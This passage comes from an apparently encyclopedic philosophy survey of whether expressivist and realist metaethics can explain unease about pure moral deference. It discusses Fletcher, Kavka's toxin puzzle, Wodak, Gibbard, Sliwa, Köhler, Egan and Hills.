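If a sentiment is neither true nor false, a speaker cannot recommend it to a hearer as true. Fletcher thinks the speaker can still recommend it in two ways, by saying that it would be desirable to have or that it is fitting, meaning that its object merits it. Fletcher argues that hearing either claim does not normally produce the sentiment.

To show that usefulness is not enough, he cites Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning. You are then free to change your mind and not drink.

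You know that by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and that drinking the toxin will not change this. You therefore expect not to drink it, which means you do not intend to. The contract also rules out tricks, such as hiring a hypnotist or arranging a penalty for not drinking. Kavka concludes that forming the intention is impossible or extremely difficult. An intention has to rest on reasons for the intended act, and the money gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it.

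Similarly, you could not simply decide to be angry at an arbitrary stranger, even if your anger would avert a disaster or get you tenure, because the stranger has done nothing to be angry about. The reward would only give you a reason to want to be angry, and you might look for a way to become angry.

However, the toxin puzzle does not show that attitudes differ from beliefs. Kavka himself says that people cannot believe whatever they want, and a million dollars would not help anyone believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. So the difference between the boxing verdict and the stadium's address must come from what happens when a speaker says that a state of mind is correct. If a trustworthy friend tells you it is correct to believe that the stadium is on 21st Street, you will believe it is there. If she tells you only that it would be fitting to resent a certain man, you may accept that and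 still feel no resentment.

### How sentiments form and change

Fletcher explains the difficulty by three features of moral sentiments. One is that they are responses to properties their objects appear to have. For instance, a woman is angry at a colleague because he has not done his share of the work, and angry at what he did because it burdened others. She may be mistaken about this, but she must have some idea of what she is angry about.

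People also experience their sentiments as merited. Someone who feels disgust at a man's discriminatory behavior feels that the behavior merits it. Unless she has evidence to the contrary, she treats her disgust as evidence that the behavior is wrong.

Finally, people have less rational control over their sentiments than over their beliefs. A sentiment typically changes because a person learns something about its object or about how it arose. For example, she might stop being angry at a man when she learns that he acted in self-defense, or when she realizes that her bad mood made her misread his remark. But guilt or resentment often persists even after she stops thinking that anyone deserves it. Sentiments can also keep a person from accepting a new moral judgment, such as that she ought to give away much more of her income.

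When a colleague says only that her cousin did something immoral, the hearer does not know what he would be angry about. He may be able to infer that he would be angry if he knew what the cousin did, but this is a belief about how he would feel, and he does not yet feel it. Unless he imagines a particular misdeed, he lacks the sentiment that the expressivist identifies with the judgment.

The hearer in the death penalty case already has the relevant information, and it has left him either accepting executions or undecided. If he does not blame the people who carry them out, that seems to him the right response to what he knows. The speaker tells him nothing new about the punishment and gives him no independent reason to think that anything has distorted his feelings. Fletcher finds it hard to imagine the hearer's sentiments changing completely under these conditions. He compares the hearer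 to someone who finds a certain food disgusting. If an expert critic tells her it is delicious, she may concede that her disgust is unwarranted, but she will probably still feel it.

This is more convincing about the man who had judged the death penalty permissible than about the man who was undecided. Someone who is torn probably already feels some indignation about executions, and a trusted friend's opinion might tip him. The thesis is therefore strongest when the hearer doesn't know what the act was or already feels the opposite.

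The explanation also seems to treat moral judgments as feelings a person has at a particular moment, but often they are not. Someone can judge that slavery is wrong while calmly reading a train timetable. Expressivists can respond by identifying the judgment with something more lasting. Hengst (2022), in *Expressing Moral Belief*, argues that a moral belief is a disposition to be in a desire-like state. As a toy example, he treats "murder is wrong" as expressing a disposition to be for blaming people for murder.

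If the judgment is a disposition to blame the cousin on learning what happened, the hearer presumably had it before his colleague said anything, because he already disapproved of acts of that kind. She told him just that the cousin had done one of the things for which he blames people, so his judgment may only look like deference. In the death penalty case, he would have to become disposed to blame people whom he was not disposed to blame before. This is a much larger change, and it seems about as hard as coming to feel differently.

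### Whether deference should be as hard for children and drunks

Hyun raises the same kind of objection here as he does to the No-Truth Account. If this reasoning works, it works equally well for the cases that trouble nobody. As he reconstructs it, the argument rests on the claim that people cannot adopt a sentiment just because they learn that it would be desirable or fitting. This claim is not limited to sober adults, so the drunk man and four-year-old Cynthia should find deference just as difficult. If that difficulty is what makes people uneasy, they should be just as uneasy about these two. Hyun takes no stand on whether the extended argument is sound, but claims that it is as good as the original unless the original has some other support.

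Fletcher's account of how sentiments change also supports distinguishing the drunk man from the man in the death penalty case. On this account, a person's sentiments can change when she learns that something has distorted them. The drunk man thinks his joke was harmless, but he knows he is drunk, which gives him a reason to distrust his reaction. He also remembers the joke and can presumably see that his friend is upset, so he knows what he might feel guilty about. The man in the death penalty case has no evidence that his judgment is impaired, so the drunk man should find it easier to take someone's word.

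Cynthia knows what she did, and her father both tells her that stealing is wrong and scolds her. A scolding can make a small child feel ashamed whether or not she accepts anything on her father's authority. So Fletcher could say that she gets the sentiment from the scolding.

This reply does not work if we change the case. Suppose that Cynthia overhears the word "adultery" and asks her father about it. He says calmly that adultery is wrong and that he will explain what it is when she is older, and she takes his word for it. She knows no more about adultery than the adult who hears from the colleague knows about what the cousin did, so she should find it just as hard to form a sentiment. Yet her deference would trouble few people. An expressivist could say, perhaps rightly, that she has only learned to repeat a sentence. But on his view that adult has not formed a moral judgment either. If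 only the adult's deference seems odd, the difficulty of forming the sentiment cannot be the whole explanation. People apparently expect something of adults that they do not expect of small children.

### Resentment on a friend's word

People often seem to resent someone because of what a friend has said, but they usually have more to go on than the friend's bare verdict. A woman might tell her friend that her former husband treated her abominably, and the friend might resent him for years without ever meeting him. Usually, though, the woman also says what he did, or her friend imagines it, or her distress shows how much he hurt her. A proper test would need the woman to say calmly that he did something wrong and then change the subject. Many people would probably still think less warmly of him, but it is hard to tell whether this would be resentment of him or loyalty to her.

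In *Approving on the Basis of Moral and Aesthetic Testimony*, Wodak (2021) argues that bare moral testimony can give people good reason to disapprove. He focuses on approval and disapproval because they are thinner attitudes than blame or appreciation, so it is more plausible that people can form them on testimony. Both still involve feeling. Approval, for instance, is partly a warm feeling toward its object, not merely a belief that the object is good.

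He also doubts that people cannot blame someone for an act they know nothing about. He blames many chief executives for their policies without knowing who they are, and he asks why people can't likewise blame someone they know for an act that nobody has described to them. The cases differ, however, because a person who blames an unknown executive for a policy knows what she is angry about, whereas the hearer who knows only that the cousin did something immoral does not.

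Wodak's main argument compares two cases. In each, someone you know to be highly reliable reports an act, and you disapprove of it. Wei reports seeing someone do something wrong, while Xiao reports only seeing someone do something. You seem to have less reason to disapprove in Xiao's case. The only relevant difference is that Wei called the act wrong, so Wei's verdict must have given you some reason to disapprove.

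The reason can also be stronger or weaker. You would have less reason to disapprove if your informant were only fairly reliable, and more if an extremely reliable informant called the act evil and monstrous. Wodak concludes that testimony can give strong enough reasons to justify disapproval. He adds that people who witness wrongdoing can surely be justified in disapproving of it, though they seldom study it for long first.

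Fletcher might reply that Wei's verdict gives you a reason to believe that disapproval is fitting, and that people easily confuse this with a reason to disapprove. But one of Wodak's other examples suggests that people can tell the two apart. Banzai hears that someone said something funny, and laughs. Ed hears only that someone said something, and also laughs. Banzai has more reason than Ed to believe that laughter would be fitting, but he does not seem to have more reason to laugh. If people were confusing the two kinds of reason, Banzai would seem to have more reason to laugh. Wodak accepts that an opponent can insist that disapproval is like laughter in this respect, but he does not think this is a good response.

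If he is right, people can rationally disapprove of something on the basis of a bare verdict, at least when they trust the speaker enough. They may still find this difficult, just as someone who knows that a spider is harmless may fear it anyway. But if a person has good reason to disapprove, and manages to do so on a friend's word, it is unclear what others should find off-putting. If someone overcame his fear of spiders because an expert told him they were harmless, people might be impressed or might not believe him, but they would not be uneasy. The difficulty of deferring can explain why people doubt that someone has really adopted a moral judgment, but it does not so easily explain why they think he should not have adopted it.

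### Stevenson on moral language and influence

Some emotivists have reason to expect that attitudes often pass from one person to another through speech. Charles Stevenson, along with Ayer one of the best-known emotivists, thought that people use moral language largely to influence one another. In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms*, he accepts a definition of "good" only if people who understand it can then say everything they want to say by using the word in that sense. If people also want to change the attitudes of others, a definition on which "good" merely describes the speaker's attitudes would fail this test.

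According to the encyclopedia article *Emotive Theory of Ethics*, emotivists think moral talk works partly because people are susceptible to the emotions others express, and Stevenson identified a statement's emotive meaning with its tendency to affect people in this way. As Leslie Allan explains Stevenson's view, a speaker who uses an ethical term expresses an attitude and, in effect, invites the hearer to share it. On this view, an ethical dispute ends only when the two sides' attitudes agree, even if they still disagree about some of the facts.

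On this view, someone who says that eating meat is wrong usually wants the hearer to disapprove of it too. If the hearer comes to disapprove, the remark has served its purpose. So when a man becomes a vegetarian because his wife says that eating meat is immoral, this looks like an ordinary success of moral language. If speech rarely changed people's attitudes, it would be strange for people to keep using moral language to change them.

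An emotivist can reply that a speaker can change someone's attitude without getting him to defer. People in a crowd may become indignant because the speaker is shouting and everyone else is indignant, not because they have judged the speaker reliable about morality. In other cases a speaker changes people's feelings by describing what someone did, which gives them something to be indignant about. But when a reliable stranger says in a flat voice that an act was wrong, the hearer is given neither a show of emotion nor a description of the act. So an emotivist can consistently think that moral talk spreads attitudes and that people seldom adopt one just because someone says an act was wrong. This is also why Fletcher can allow that speech sometimes causes people to have an attitude, while denying that they can rationally form it on someone's word alone.

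Given this reply, the emotivist can no longer explain the unease simply by saying that attitudes do not pass from person to person as information does, because they often pass easily in conversation. She has to say that people can pick up attitudes from a friend without noticing, but can hardly adopt one deliberately on the grounds that the friend is reliable. That would explain why deliberate deference seems odder. But picking up a moral view without noticing is hardly more admirable than taking it from someone one has good reason to trust. If the unease includes disapproval of the person who defers, the emotivist has not explained why that person seems more at fault than someone who is easily swayed.

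### Plans and accepted norms

Fletcher says he is unsure whether an analogue of his thesis is false for any form of noncognitivism. There is some reason to think it is false for Gibbard's, since people often adopt plans on advice. A driver plans to go left because his wife tells him to, and a patient plans to take a pill every morning because her doctor told her to.

Kavka's account of intentions helps explain why it is easy to form one on someone else's say-so. An intention rests on reasons for the intended act, and one person can tell another about those reasons. If the billionaire had offered a million dollars for actually drinking the toxin, anyone who trusted him and was willing to be ill for a day could have planned to drink it. People can also accept a norm without first having any particular feeling. A new member of a club may accept its rule against using phones at dinner as soon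 as someone mentions it.

A defender of Gibbard could reply that the driver and the patient only learn how to get what they already want, which is to reach a destination or to get well. A moral judgment is supposed to be different. Someone who plans never to eat meat because it is wrong plans to avoid it even if she wants it and eating it would serve all her other aims. Such a plan may be harder to adopt on another person's word. Yet people sometimes commit to rules without seeing their point, as when a novice joins a monastery and trusts his abbot's judgment about how to live. If this is enough for a moral judgment, pure moral deference is possible and perhaps not very difficult. That may suit an expressivist who wants to allow for legitimate deference, but he can then no longer use Fletcher's explanation of the unease.

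In Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), to judge that an act is wrong is, roughly, to accept norms on which it makes sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to be angry at him. Someone might accept such norms on a friend's word without coming to feel guilt or anger. She would then have made the moral judgment, but her feelings would not match the norms she accepts. So Gibbard could explain the unease by this mismatch instead of by the difficulty of making the judgment. But this explanation does not require expressivism, because a realist can say much the same thing.

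### Hybrid theories and realism about fitting sentiments

Fletcher thinks his thesis can help any theory that connects moral judgments closely enough with moral sentiments, and he does not present it as an argument for expressivism. He also extends the thesis to judgments about beauty and about what is good for a person.

Hybrid theorists can use this idea because they think a moral judgment includes a sentiment as well as a belief. Someone who defers about boxing might easily acquire the belief without the sentiment, and so have only part of the judgment. On a related view, which Fletcher adapts from Tresan, moral judgments are beliefs, but a belief counts as a moral judgment only if a desire-like state accompanies it. Similarly, a man counts as a husband only if he has a spouse, although the spouse is not part of him. A belief formed on testimony without such a state is therefore not a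 moral judgment.

But some hybrid theories don't require a new sentiment for each new judgment. On the first version of Ridge's theory, a utilitarian who already disapproves of whatever fails to maximize utility needs only the belief that eating meat fails to do so, and she could get that belief from someone she trusts. So Fletcher's explanation works best for hybrid theories on which the judgment includes a sentiment about eating meat in particular.

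Some realists can use the thesis too. Suppose to judge an act wrong is to believe it is fitting to resent the person who did it. This can be a realist view if there are facts about which sentiments are fitting that do not depend on what anyone feels. Fletcher calls it realist-sentimentalism. A person can believe that resentment is fitting without feeling any, so on this view she can defer. But she then lacks a sentiment that she considers fitting.

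Fletcher gives the example of someone who hears only that Colin is admirable. She may believe this, and perhaps even know it, but she does not admire Colin, because she has no idea what there is to admire. The hearer who believes on his colleague's word that the cousin acted wrongly is in a similar position. The man in the death penalty case is worse off, because he already knows about the punishment and does not blame the people who carry it out. If he now believes on a friend's word that they deserve blame, his feelings are likely to conflict with his belief. Fletcher says that this conflict is at least a kind of discord and may be irrational, and he suggests that it makes the deference seem problematic.

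This suggestion faces a difficulty, because people can have the same discord between belief and feeling without deferring to anyone. Fletcher mentions someone who convinces himself that eating meat is wrong but cannot blame the people who eat it. Another man might accept that eating meat is wrong because his wife says so, and be equally unable to blame meat-eaters. The two men have the same beliefs and feelings, but the husband probably seems odder. If he does, people must be reacting at least partly to how he formed his judgment. A realist-sentimentalist could reply that the man who reasoned it out has at least considered what makes eating meat wrong, so his feelings may come to match his belief. But this reply appeals to his grasp of the reasons, and not only to the discord.

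Many realists cannot use the explanation in this form. Fletcher lists Brink, Enoch, G. E. Moore and Peter Railton among those who reject realist-sentimentalism. He thinks realists who see no connection between moral judgments and moral sentiments will have the most trouble explaining the unease. So if his explanation is right, the unease favors theories that connect moral judgment with sentiment, some of which are realist, over theories that do not. It may also count against expressivists who identify moral judgments with plans and do not tie those plans to feelings.

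Realists who deny that moral judgment is by nature connected to feeling can still agree that people usually feel something about acts they think are wrong, and explain this as an ordinary fact about human psychology. On this view, if a man says that watching boxing is wrong but feels nothing about it, people may find him strange simply because they have met few others like him.

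## Whether expressivism leaves room for legitimate moral deference

Expressivists usually explain the unease by finding something wrong with moral deference. They say either that the person who defers has no truth to gain, or that she claims to have adopted an attitude that people can hardly adopt on someone else's word. But some moral deference is plainly reasonable. If expressivism implies that there is nothing to defer to, expressivists cannot explain why such deference is reasonable, and that would count heavily against their theory however well it explained the unease.

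### The biased person and the wiser friend

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, describes a student named Susan whose friends keep playing pranks on a new girl in her class. Susan worries that this is bullying, but her friends insist that they are only teasing. Even if she knows how the pranks affect the girl, she may be unable to decide whether they are bullying. People tend to judge their friends leniently, so she has reason to distrust her own verdict. But she does not know how far to correct for this bias, and if she tries, she may condemn harmless jokes. Sliwa thinks that asking someone else is the best she can do. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* describes a similar case, in which a teacher named John worries that his irritation with a disruptive student will make him grade the student's paper too harshly. He asks a colleague what the paper deserves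 and gives it that grade.

Susan and John each have a bias that affects their judgment on a particular occasion, so their deference is arguably impure. But people can also have good reason to defer when nothing is distorting their judgment. Sliwa compares drawing some moral distinctions to reading X-rays, which people learn by looking at many of them. Someone who grew up with many siblings may notice unfairness that an only child misses. If a person has a friend like this who has usually turned out to be right when they disagreed, it seems sensible to take her word on a question of fairness, and doing so is pure moral deference.

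An emotivist could perhaps say that Susan is trying to find out how she would feel about the pranks if the pranksters were strangers. Deference to a wiser friend is harder to explain. Even at its best, the deferring person's judgment is worse than her friend's, so she is not trying to recover an unimpaired judgment of her own. The emotivist also cannot call the friend wiser in the ordinary sense, which is that her moral judgments are more often correct. If the friend's disapproval is just another feeling, it is hard to see why anyone has more reason to adopt it than to adopt her taste for olives.

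Refusing to defer can also be a fault. Suppose a manager knows he is prejudiced against some of his employees but won't take anyone's word about whether he treats them fairly. Most people would call him arrogant. If there were nothing to defer to, his refusal would be no worse than declining to copy someone's taste in food.

### What it is to call someone morally reliable

Quasi-realists can answer that "reliable" is itself an evaluative word. Someone who calls her friend a good judge of moral questions endorses the way the friend reaches her judgments. Roughly, she is committed to adopting the judgments the friend reaches that way. This commitment is a conative attitude, like disapproval of stealing, but directed at a way of forming moral judgments.

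Köhler (2021), in *How to Have Your Quasi-Cake and Quasi-Eat It Too*, describes the general strategy behind this answer. Expressivists can treat "we can come to know whether donating to charity is required" and "I might be mistaken about abortion" as normative claims and explain them, like "eating meat is wrong", by the attitudes they express. They need not accept their opponents' account of what "know" and "mistaken" ordinarily mean, or assume that these words describe a relation between a mind and a moral reality.

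Susan's case shows how this works for reliability. Suppose that she consults someone called Maya, and that to judge an act wrong is to disapprove of it.

1. Susan has attitudes toward ways of judging how people treat one another. She favors judgments by people who have nothing to gain, have heard from everyone involved and notice small humiliations. She is wary of judgments by people who would hate to find their friends guilty.
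2. She believes that Maya judges in the way she favors, and that she herself cannot do so this time. These are ordinary beliefs about two people.
3. Because of these attitudes and beliefs, Susan regards Maya as the more reliable judge of the pranks. She is committed to disapproving of them if Maya does.
4. Maya says that the pranks are wrong. Susan takes her to be sincere, and so learns that Maya disapproves of them.
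5. Susan is now committed to disapproving too. If she goes on finding the pranks acceptable, her attitudes clash in the way that Blackburn's account of conditionals describes.

Susan can defer to Maya's judgment as one formed in a way she endorses, without thinking that Maya has detected a moral fact that exists apart from anyone's attitudes. If she adds that Maya knows the pranks are wrong, she endorses both Maya's judgment and the way Maya reached it. Maya's disapproval differs in this respect from her taste for olives, since few people care how anyone came to like olives.

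Suppose Susan and Maya have disagreed about twenty moral questions, and that after further thought Susan sided with Maya on fifteen of them. On this account, Susan can count Maya as reliable because of this record, and not merely because Maya agrees with her, since Susan changed her mind in those fifteen cases. When Susan says that Maya was right fifteen times, she is relying on moral judgments that she now accepts. But a realist would also have to check Maya's verdicts against moral judgments that the realist accepts. Unlike Susan, the realist takes the record as evidence that Maya's verdicts match facts that do not depend on anyone's attitudes.

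A realist may still ask why impartial and attentive people should be good at telling what is wrong. On Köhler's approach, this is a moral question, which a quasi-realist can answer with moral claims. Köhler points out that expressivists can use some normative claims to explain others, for example, that torturing animals is wrong because inflicting pain is wrong. Similarly, Susan can say that humiliating people for fun is wrong and that Maya notices humiliation that others miss. If both claims are true, it is no accident that Maya is usually right about pranks. This explanation will not convince someone who does not already care about humiliation, and realists may think that a real explanation of reliability should. Valencia Pacheco (2023), in *Expressivism and Moral Epistemology*, argues that expressivists can explain the reliability of moral judgments by securing a non-accidental connection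 between those judgments and the truth.

A harder problem for the quasi-realist is that testimony often makes people more confident without convincing them. If Maya has been right in three out of four past disagreements, perhaps Susan should become fairly confident, but not certain, that the pranks are wrong. Disapproval comes in degrees too, but these seem to match how wrong a person thinks an act is, not how sure she is that it is wrong. Susan might be certain that the pranks are slightly wrong, or only suspect that they are very wrong. To describe someone whom testimony has only partly persuaded, an expressivist has to find some feature of her attitudes, other than their strength, that corresponds to her confidence.

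### Gibbard on trusting oneself and trusting others

In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings*, Gibbard argued that anyone who thinks about how to live has to give other people some authority. He began with the authority people give themselves. Nobody can work out all her norms afresh every time she needs one. Suppose a doctor decided last year, after long thought, that she should never mislead patients about their chances. She relies on that decision today even if she has forgotten some of her reasons, because the careful thought behind it counts, for her, in favor of accepting the norm now. If she gave no weight to her earlier conclusions, she could hardly reason at all, since even a short piece of reasoning takes time.

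But if she trusts her earlier judgment because she was calm, well informed and attentive when she made it, she should notice that other people can be too. She also got many of her norms from parents, teachers and friends, long before she could assess them. If other people's influence counted for nothing, she would have little reason to trust the judgment it helped form. Gibbard concluded that she cannot consistently trust herself and give no weight to anyone else. In a passage that Sliwa quotes, he wrote that if someone else independently finds a norm credible under the right conditions, "I must take that as favoring my own accepting the norm."

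Gibbard thought that another person's moral opinion could carry some weight of its own. This goes further than saying that people can teach one another about morality. A good teacher may just ask questions, as Socrates did, until the student sees the answer for herself. The student then has no need to give the teacher's opinion any weight.

Gibbard (2007) opened a later series of lectures with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's claim that people mostly jump to their moral conclusions by emotional intuition, though they are often convinced they reasoned their way there. If Haidt is right, it is harder to justify trusting only oneself. The doctor cannot say she trusts her own verdicts because she has checked the reasoning behind them if she seldom has. She might respond by trusting both herself and others less, but she would still have no reason to treat her own intuitions as the only ones that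 count.

The argument is limited, since it requires only giving other people's judgments some weight, which is much less than adopting them. And the doctor may have a better reason to trust her earlier self than to trust a stranger, because she and her earlier self care about the same things. If a calm and well-informed aristocrat tells an egalitarian that servants should know their place, the egalitarian may see no reason to become even slightly less egalitarian. Gibbard's argument is most persuasive about people whose basic outlook one largely shares, and Maya is probably such a person for Susan. Even so, it shows that an expressivist's own account of moral thinking can give her reasons to approve of moral deference.

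### The dilemma

If expressivists can account so well for reasonable moral deference, it is unclear how they can explain the unease about pure moral deference. Sliwa makes this point in a footnote. She grants that emotivists can easily explain why moral testimony seems troubling, but finds their views implausible because they cannot account for moral disagreement. More sophisticated noncognitivists such as Gibbard can account for disagreement, she says, but they have no explanation "readily at hand" of the asymmetry between moral and nonmoral testimony. Sliwa denies that there is such an asymmetry, but thinks that if there is one, it puzzles both realists and plausible noncognitivists.

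This suggests a dilemma for quasi-realists. If they earn the right to speak of moral knowledge and expertise, they face McGrath's puzzle just as realists do, and the unease gives them no advantage. If they do not, they may be able to explain the unease as Ayer could have, but they cannot explain why it is sensible to consult a wiser friend.

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* extends the puzzle even to views on which only a few moral questions have the same answers for everyone. David Velleman, for example, thinks that all agents necessarily aim at understanding themselves, and that this shared aim gives rise to a small core of moral themes common to everyone, although much else in morality may vary from one person to another. Davia and Palmira argue that suspicion of deference about the shared core is as puzzling for Velleman as it is for a realist. Most quasi-realists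 believe in much more than a small core. They want to say, for instance, that slavery was wrong whatever its defenders thought or felt.

Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, discusses reductive realists, who hold that normative properties are identical to properties that people could also describe in non-normative terms. Critics often accuse them of relativism. Streumer argues that they can answer this charge by copying the moves that quasi-realists make, and that the remaining difference between reductive realists and expressivists is unimportant. If he is right, it would be surprising if this difference explained why many people dislike moral deference. But his argument covers only reductive realism, and quasi-realists might still differ importantly from realists such as Moore, who thought that goodness was not a natural property.

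Köhler's paper suggests a way for expressivists to avoid the dilemma. He distinguishes two projects that philosophers have called quasi-realism. One, which he calls conciliatory expressivism, aims to show that it makes sense to speak of moral truth and knowledge if expressivism is true. The other, which he calls quasi-realism proper, aims to show that people do have moral knowledge and that some moral judgments are objectively true. Köhler regards these as normative claims, which people have to defend by moral argument. He thinks expressivism itself is neutral about them.

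An expressivist could therefore say that her theory explains how it can make sense to call someone a moral expert, but leaves it to moral argument whether there are any experts and whether adults should rely on them. She would not have to predict that people are comfortable with moral deference, and she could still agree that Susan should listen to Maya. But if her theory is neutral about whether people should defer, it also gives no reason to expect unease when they do. She could add that people who feel the unease accept a norm against relying on others in moral matters, but a realist could say this too, and both would still have to explain why people accept it. So she avoids the dilemma only by giving up the claim that the unease favors her theory.

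Fletcher's explanation of the unease seems to leave more room for legitimate deference. A quasi-realist who uses it could accept that Maya knows more about fairness than Susan does and still say that Susan will have trouble coming to share Maya's disapproval.

### Whether a judgment can be incomplete until the attitude follows

Once Maya has spoken, Susan is committed to disapproving of the pranks, but she may not yet disapprove of them and may still find her friends funny. An expressivist could say that Susan has begun to judge that the pranks are wrong, but that her judgment remains incomplete until she disapproves of them. On this view, moral deference is intelligible because Susan has a good reason for her commitment, and useful because she can step in before her feelings change. But it is not entirely satisfactory, because she lacks the attitude she is committed to having.

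The view fits some of people's reactions to these cases. They might hope that Susan will spend time with the new girl and come to disapprove of the pranks for herself. She probably will, once she is less anxious to find her friends innocent, and this may be why few people object to her taking Maya's word. The man who accepts a friend's verdict on the death penalty has already considered the facts without coming to disapprove. His judgment may never be complete, and people find his deference much odder.

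It is hard to say what state of mind Susan is in before she disapproves of the pranks. If she believes only that Maya disapproves of them, she has not made a moral judgment, so she has not deferred. If she has an ordinary representational belief that the pranks are wrong, then some moral judgments are representational beliefs, which expressivists deny. If she is committed to disapproving, her attitude is at least conative, but then it is unclear why it falls short of a moral judgment.

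Susan's commitment seems to function mostly like a moral judgment. She can sincerely say that the pranks are wrong, and she can reason from that claim. If she also accepts that she should tell a teacher if the pranks are wrong, she can validly conclude that she should tell a teacher. As in the Frege-Geach problem, this inference is valid only if "wrong" means the same in both premises. An expressivist who explains that meaning by disapproval therefore has to allow that Susan's commitment is enough for her to use the word in the ordinary way. But then her judgment was complete all along, and only her feelings lagged behind. Hybrid theorists can more easily say that something is missing from her judgment, but an expressivist who followed them would have to accept that moral judgments consist partly of beliefs.

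The oddity also probably doesn't go away once the hearer has the attitude. Wodak discusses Enoch's suggestion about someone who accepts on another person's word that a war is wrong. Enoch thinks it would be "cold" and "too intellectual" of her to feel nothing about the war, but also odd for her to become indignant simply because it was wrong, without any idea of what made it wrong. People are normally indignant about something in particular, such as the bombing of a hospital. If Enoch is right, the attitude has to come from understanding what is wrong with the war. But by the time she has that attitude, she can judge the war for herself and no longer needs the testimony. A realist can equally say that what she lacked before was an understanding of the reasons.

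Wodak objects that this only moves the puzzle from the belief to the emotion. If he is right that a reliable speaker's verdict can give a hearer good reason to disapprove, Enoch still has to explain why it would be odd for her to disapprove on that basis.

One of Wodak's examples also suggests that incompleteness may not make a moral judgment any worse. A spy who has broken into a villain's laboratory finds a message from a highly reliable informant, who writes that pushing the big red button in the next room will be hard but is morally required. The spy pushes it and saves the day. The informant does not explain what the button does, so the spy can hardly have felt anything about pushing it except a determination to do so. Yet Wodak finds it intuitive that the spy had a moral reason to push it and deserves praise. People may be more tolerant here because the spy has no time to ask questions.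 But if the same judgment would seem objectionable in someone who did have time, the objection is presumably that this person did not use the time to think, rather than that they lacked an attitude.

### Whether one's deepest values could be mistaken

Susan can regard Maya as the better judge of the pranks because she can easily imagine being wrong about them herself. Egan argues in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007) that quasi-realists cannot make sense of this kind of doubt when it concerns a person's most fundamental values.

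Blackburn explains moral doubt in terms of improvement. If a woman named Nora worries that she is mistaken about eating meat, she worries that she would change her mind if she were better informed, more imaginative or more coherent in her attitudes. Egan calls a moral view stable if it would survive any such improvement. He accepts that Blackburn can explain many ordinary doubts in this way, but argues that he cannot explain the thought that one might be fundamentally mistaken:

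1. For Nora to be fundamentally mistaken, she would have to hold a moral view that was both stable and mistaken.
2. If the view is stable, no improvement would lead her to abandon it.
3. On Blackburn's account, if the view is mistaken, some improvement would lead her to abandon it.
4. So Nora cannot be fundamentally mistaken.

Nora can still think that other people are fundamentally mistaken. Suppose a man thinks the suffering of foreigners doesn't matter, and nothing he would count as an improvement would change his mind. Nora thinks it does matter, so she can say he is wrong. She therefore has to regard herself as immune to a kind of error he can make. Egan, borrowing a phrase from Blackburn, calls this "unpardonably smug".

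If Egan is right, there is a limit to how far a quasi-realist can defer on fundamental values. Suppose Nora, a quasi-realist, thinks only human beings matter morally, and a friend she admires tells her that animal suffering matters in itself. If Nora suspects that a year of working with animals would change her mind, she can treat her friend's view as evidence that it would. She would in effect be deferring to a prediction of her own improved judgment. But if she is sure that no improvement would change her mind, she cannot think that she is mistaken, so she cannot regard her friend as more reliable than herself on this question. A realist in her position could, because he could think that his view might be false even though nothing he would count as an improvement would lead him to give it up, and he might defer for that reason.

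However, very few people have grounds to be sure that a moral view of theirs would survive every possible improvement. The quasi-realist account of reliability also makes the limit less severe than it looks. To regard someone as reliable about fundamental values is to endorse adopting the judgments she reaches. If Nora regards her friend in this way, then by Nora's own standards, following her friend's judgment about animals would be an improvement. In that case, Nora's own view is not stable, and Egan's argument does not apply to it. Egan's argument rules out the thought that someone might be right about fundamental values even though no improvement would ever lead Nora to trust that person. This can hardly explain the unease, because people who are troubled when someone becomes a vegetarian on a friend's word do not usually suppose that his earlier view was stable.

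Blackburn replied to Egan that a quasi-realist need not accept that all her stable views are true. Accepting this would mean being smug about her own outlook, and she can reject smugness as she would any other objectionable attitude. His critics have answered that an expressivist still has to say what state of mind Nora is in if she thinks that a view of hers might be mistaken although no improvement would dislodge it. Some quasi-realists suspect that Egan confuses what would happen with what could happen. Nora might be confident that no improvement would lead her to abandon her view, and still think that one could. If this is all her doubt amounts to, it is consistent with her view being stable.

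In *Gibbardian Humility*, Lenman (2014) instead asks what smugness is and why it is a vice in moral conversation. He argues that a quasi-realist can show the people he disagrees with as much humility as he expects from them, and so claim no privilege in the conversation. This is a good answer to the charge of arrogance, and it would require Nora to give her friend a serious hearing. But to defer, Nora must also make sense of the thought that her friend is right and she is wrong, and a person can listen humbly without having that thought.

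Other expressivists, including Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons, deny that quasi-realists have to make sense of every thought about moral fallibility that Egan describes. Köhler lends them some support when he says that expressivists need only accommodate claims that are coherent and meaningful in ordinary practice. People often say that they might be mistaken about abortion, but it is much less clear that anyone outside philosophy says that her values might be mistaken even if no amount of information, imagination or reflection would lead her to revise them. Even a religious believer who accepts a divine command that he expects never to find acceptable on his own need not have the thought that Egan says quasi-realists cannot explain, since he presumably thinks that following God's judgment is an improvement on following his own.

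## Explanations of the unease that do not depend on metaethics

People may be uneasy about pure moral deference because they accept a norm against handing their moral thinking over to someone else, much as they accept norms against breaking promises. They can accept this norm without first settling what moral judgments are, so the unease may not depend on whether expressivism or realism is true. Anyone who offers this explanation still has to say what the norm requires, and why it should apply to morality but not to tax or geography.

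### Moral understanding and morally worthy action

In a case that Sliwa takes from Hills, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realized that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them further, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable and accepts the friend's answer that eating meat is wrong. Hills thinks that adults who can think about moral questions for themselves have strong reasons to do so, because they need moral understanding and a friend's verdict does not give them that.

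As Blanchard describes Hills's account, moral understanding requires knowing that an act is wrong, knowing why, and grasping how the reasons bear on the conclusion well enough to form new beliefs from that connection. Eleanor's friend might add that eating meat is wrong because farm animals suffer. Eleanor could believe this too and repeat it to others. But if she wonders the next week about leather shoes or oysters and has to ring her friend again, she has not understood what her friend told her.

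Understanding matters partly because people constantly meet new situations. Karen Jones, who thinks that Peter should have taken the women's word that a man was sexist, concedes that he would have been no better at recognizing the next case. Hills also thinks that understanding is essential to morally worthy action, which means doing the right thing for the right reasons. If eating meat is wrong, Eleanor does the right thing by giving it up, but she does it because of her friend's opinion and hardly at all because of the animals. McGrath, who tentatively accepts this explanation, says that a lack of understanding "detracts from the status of her action".

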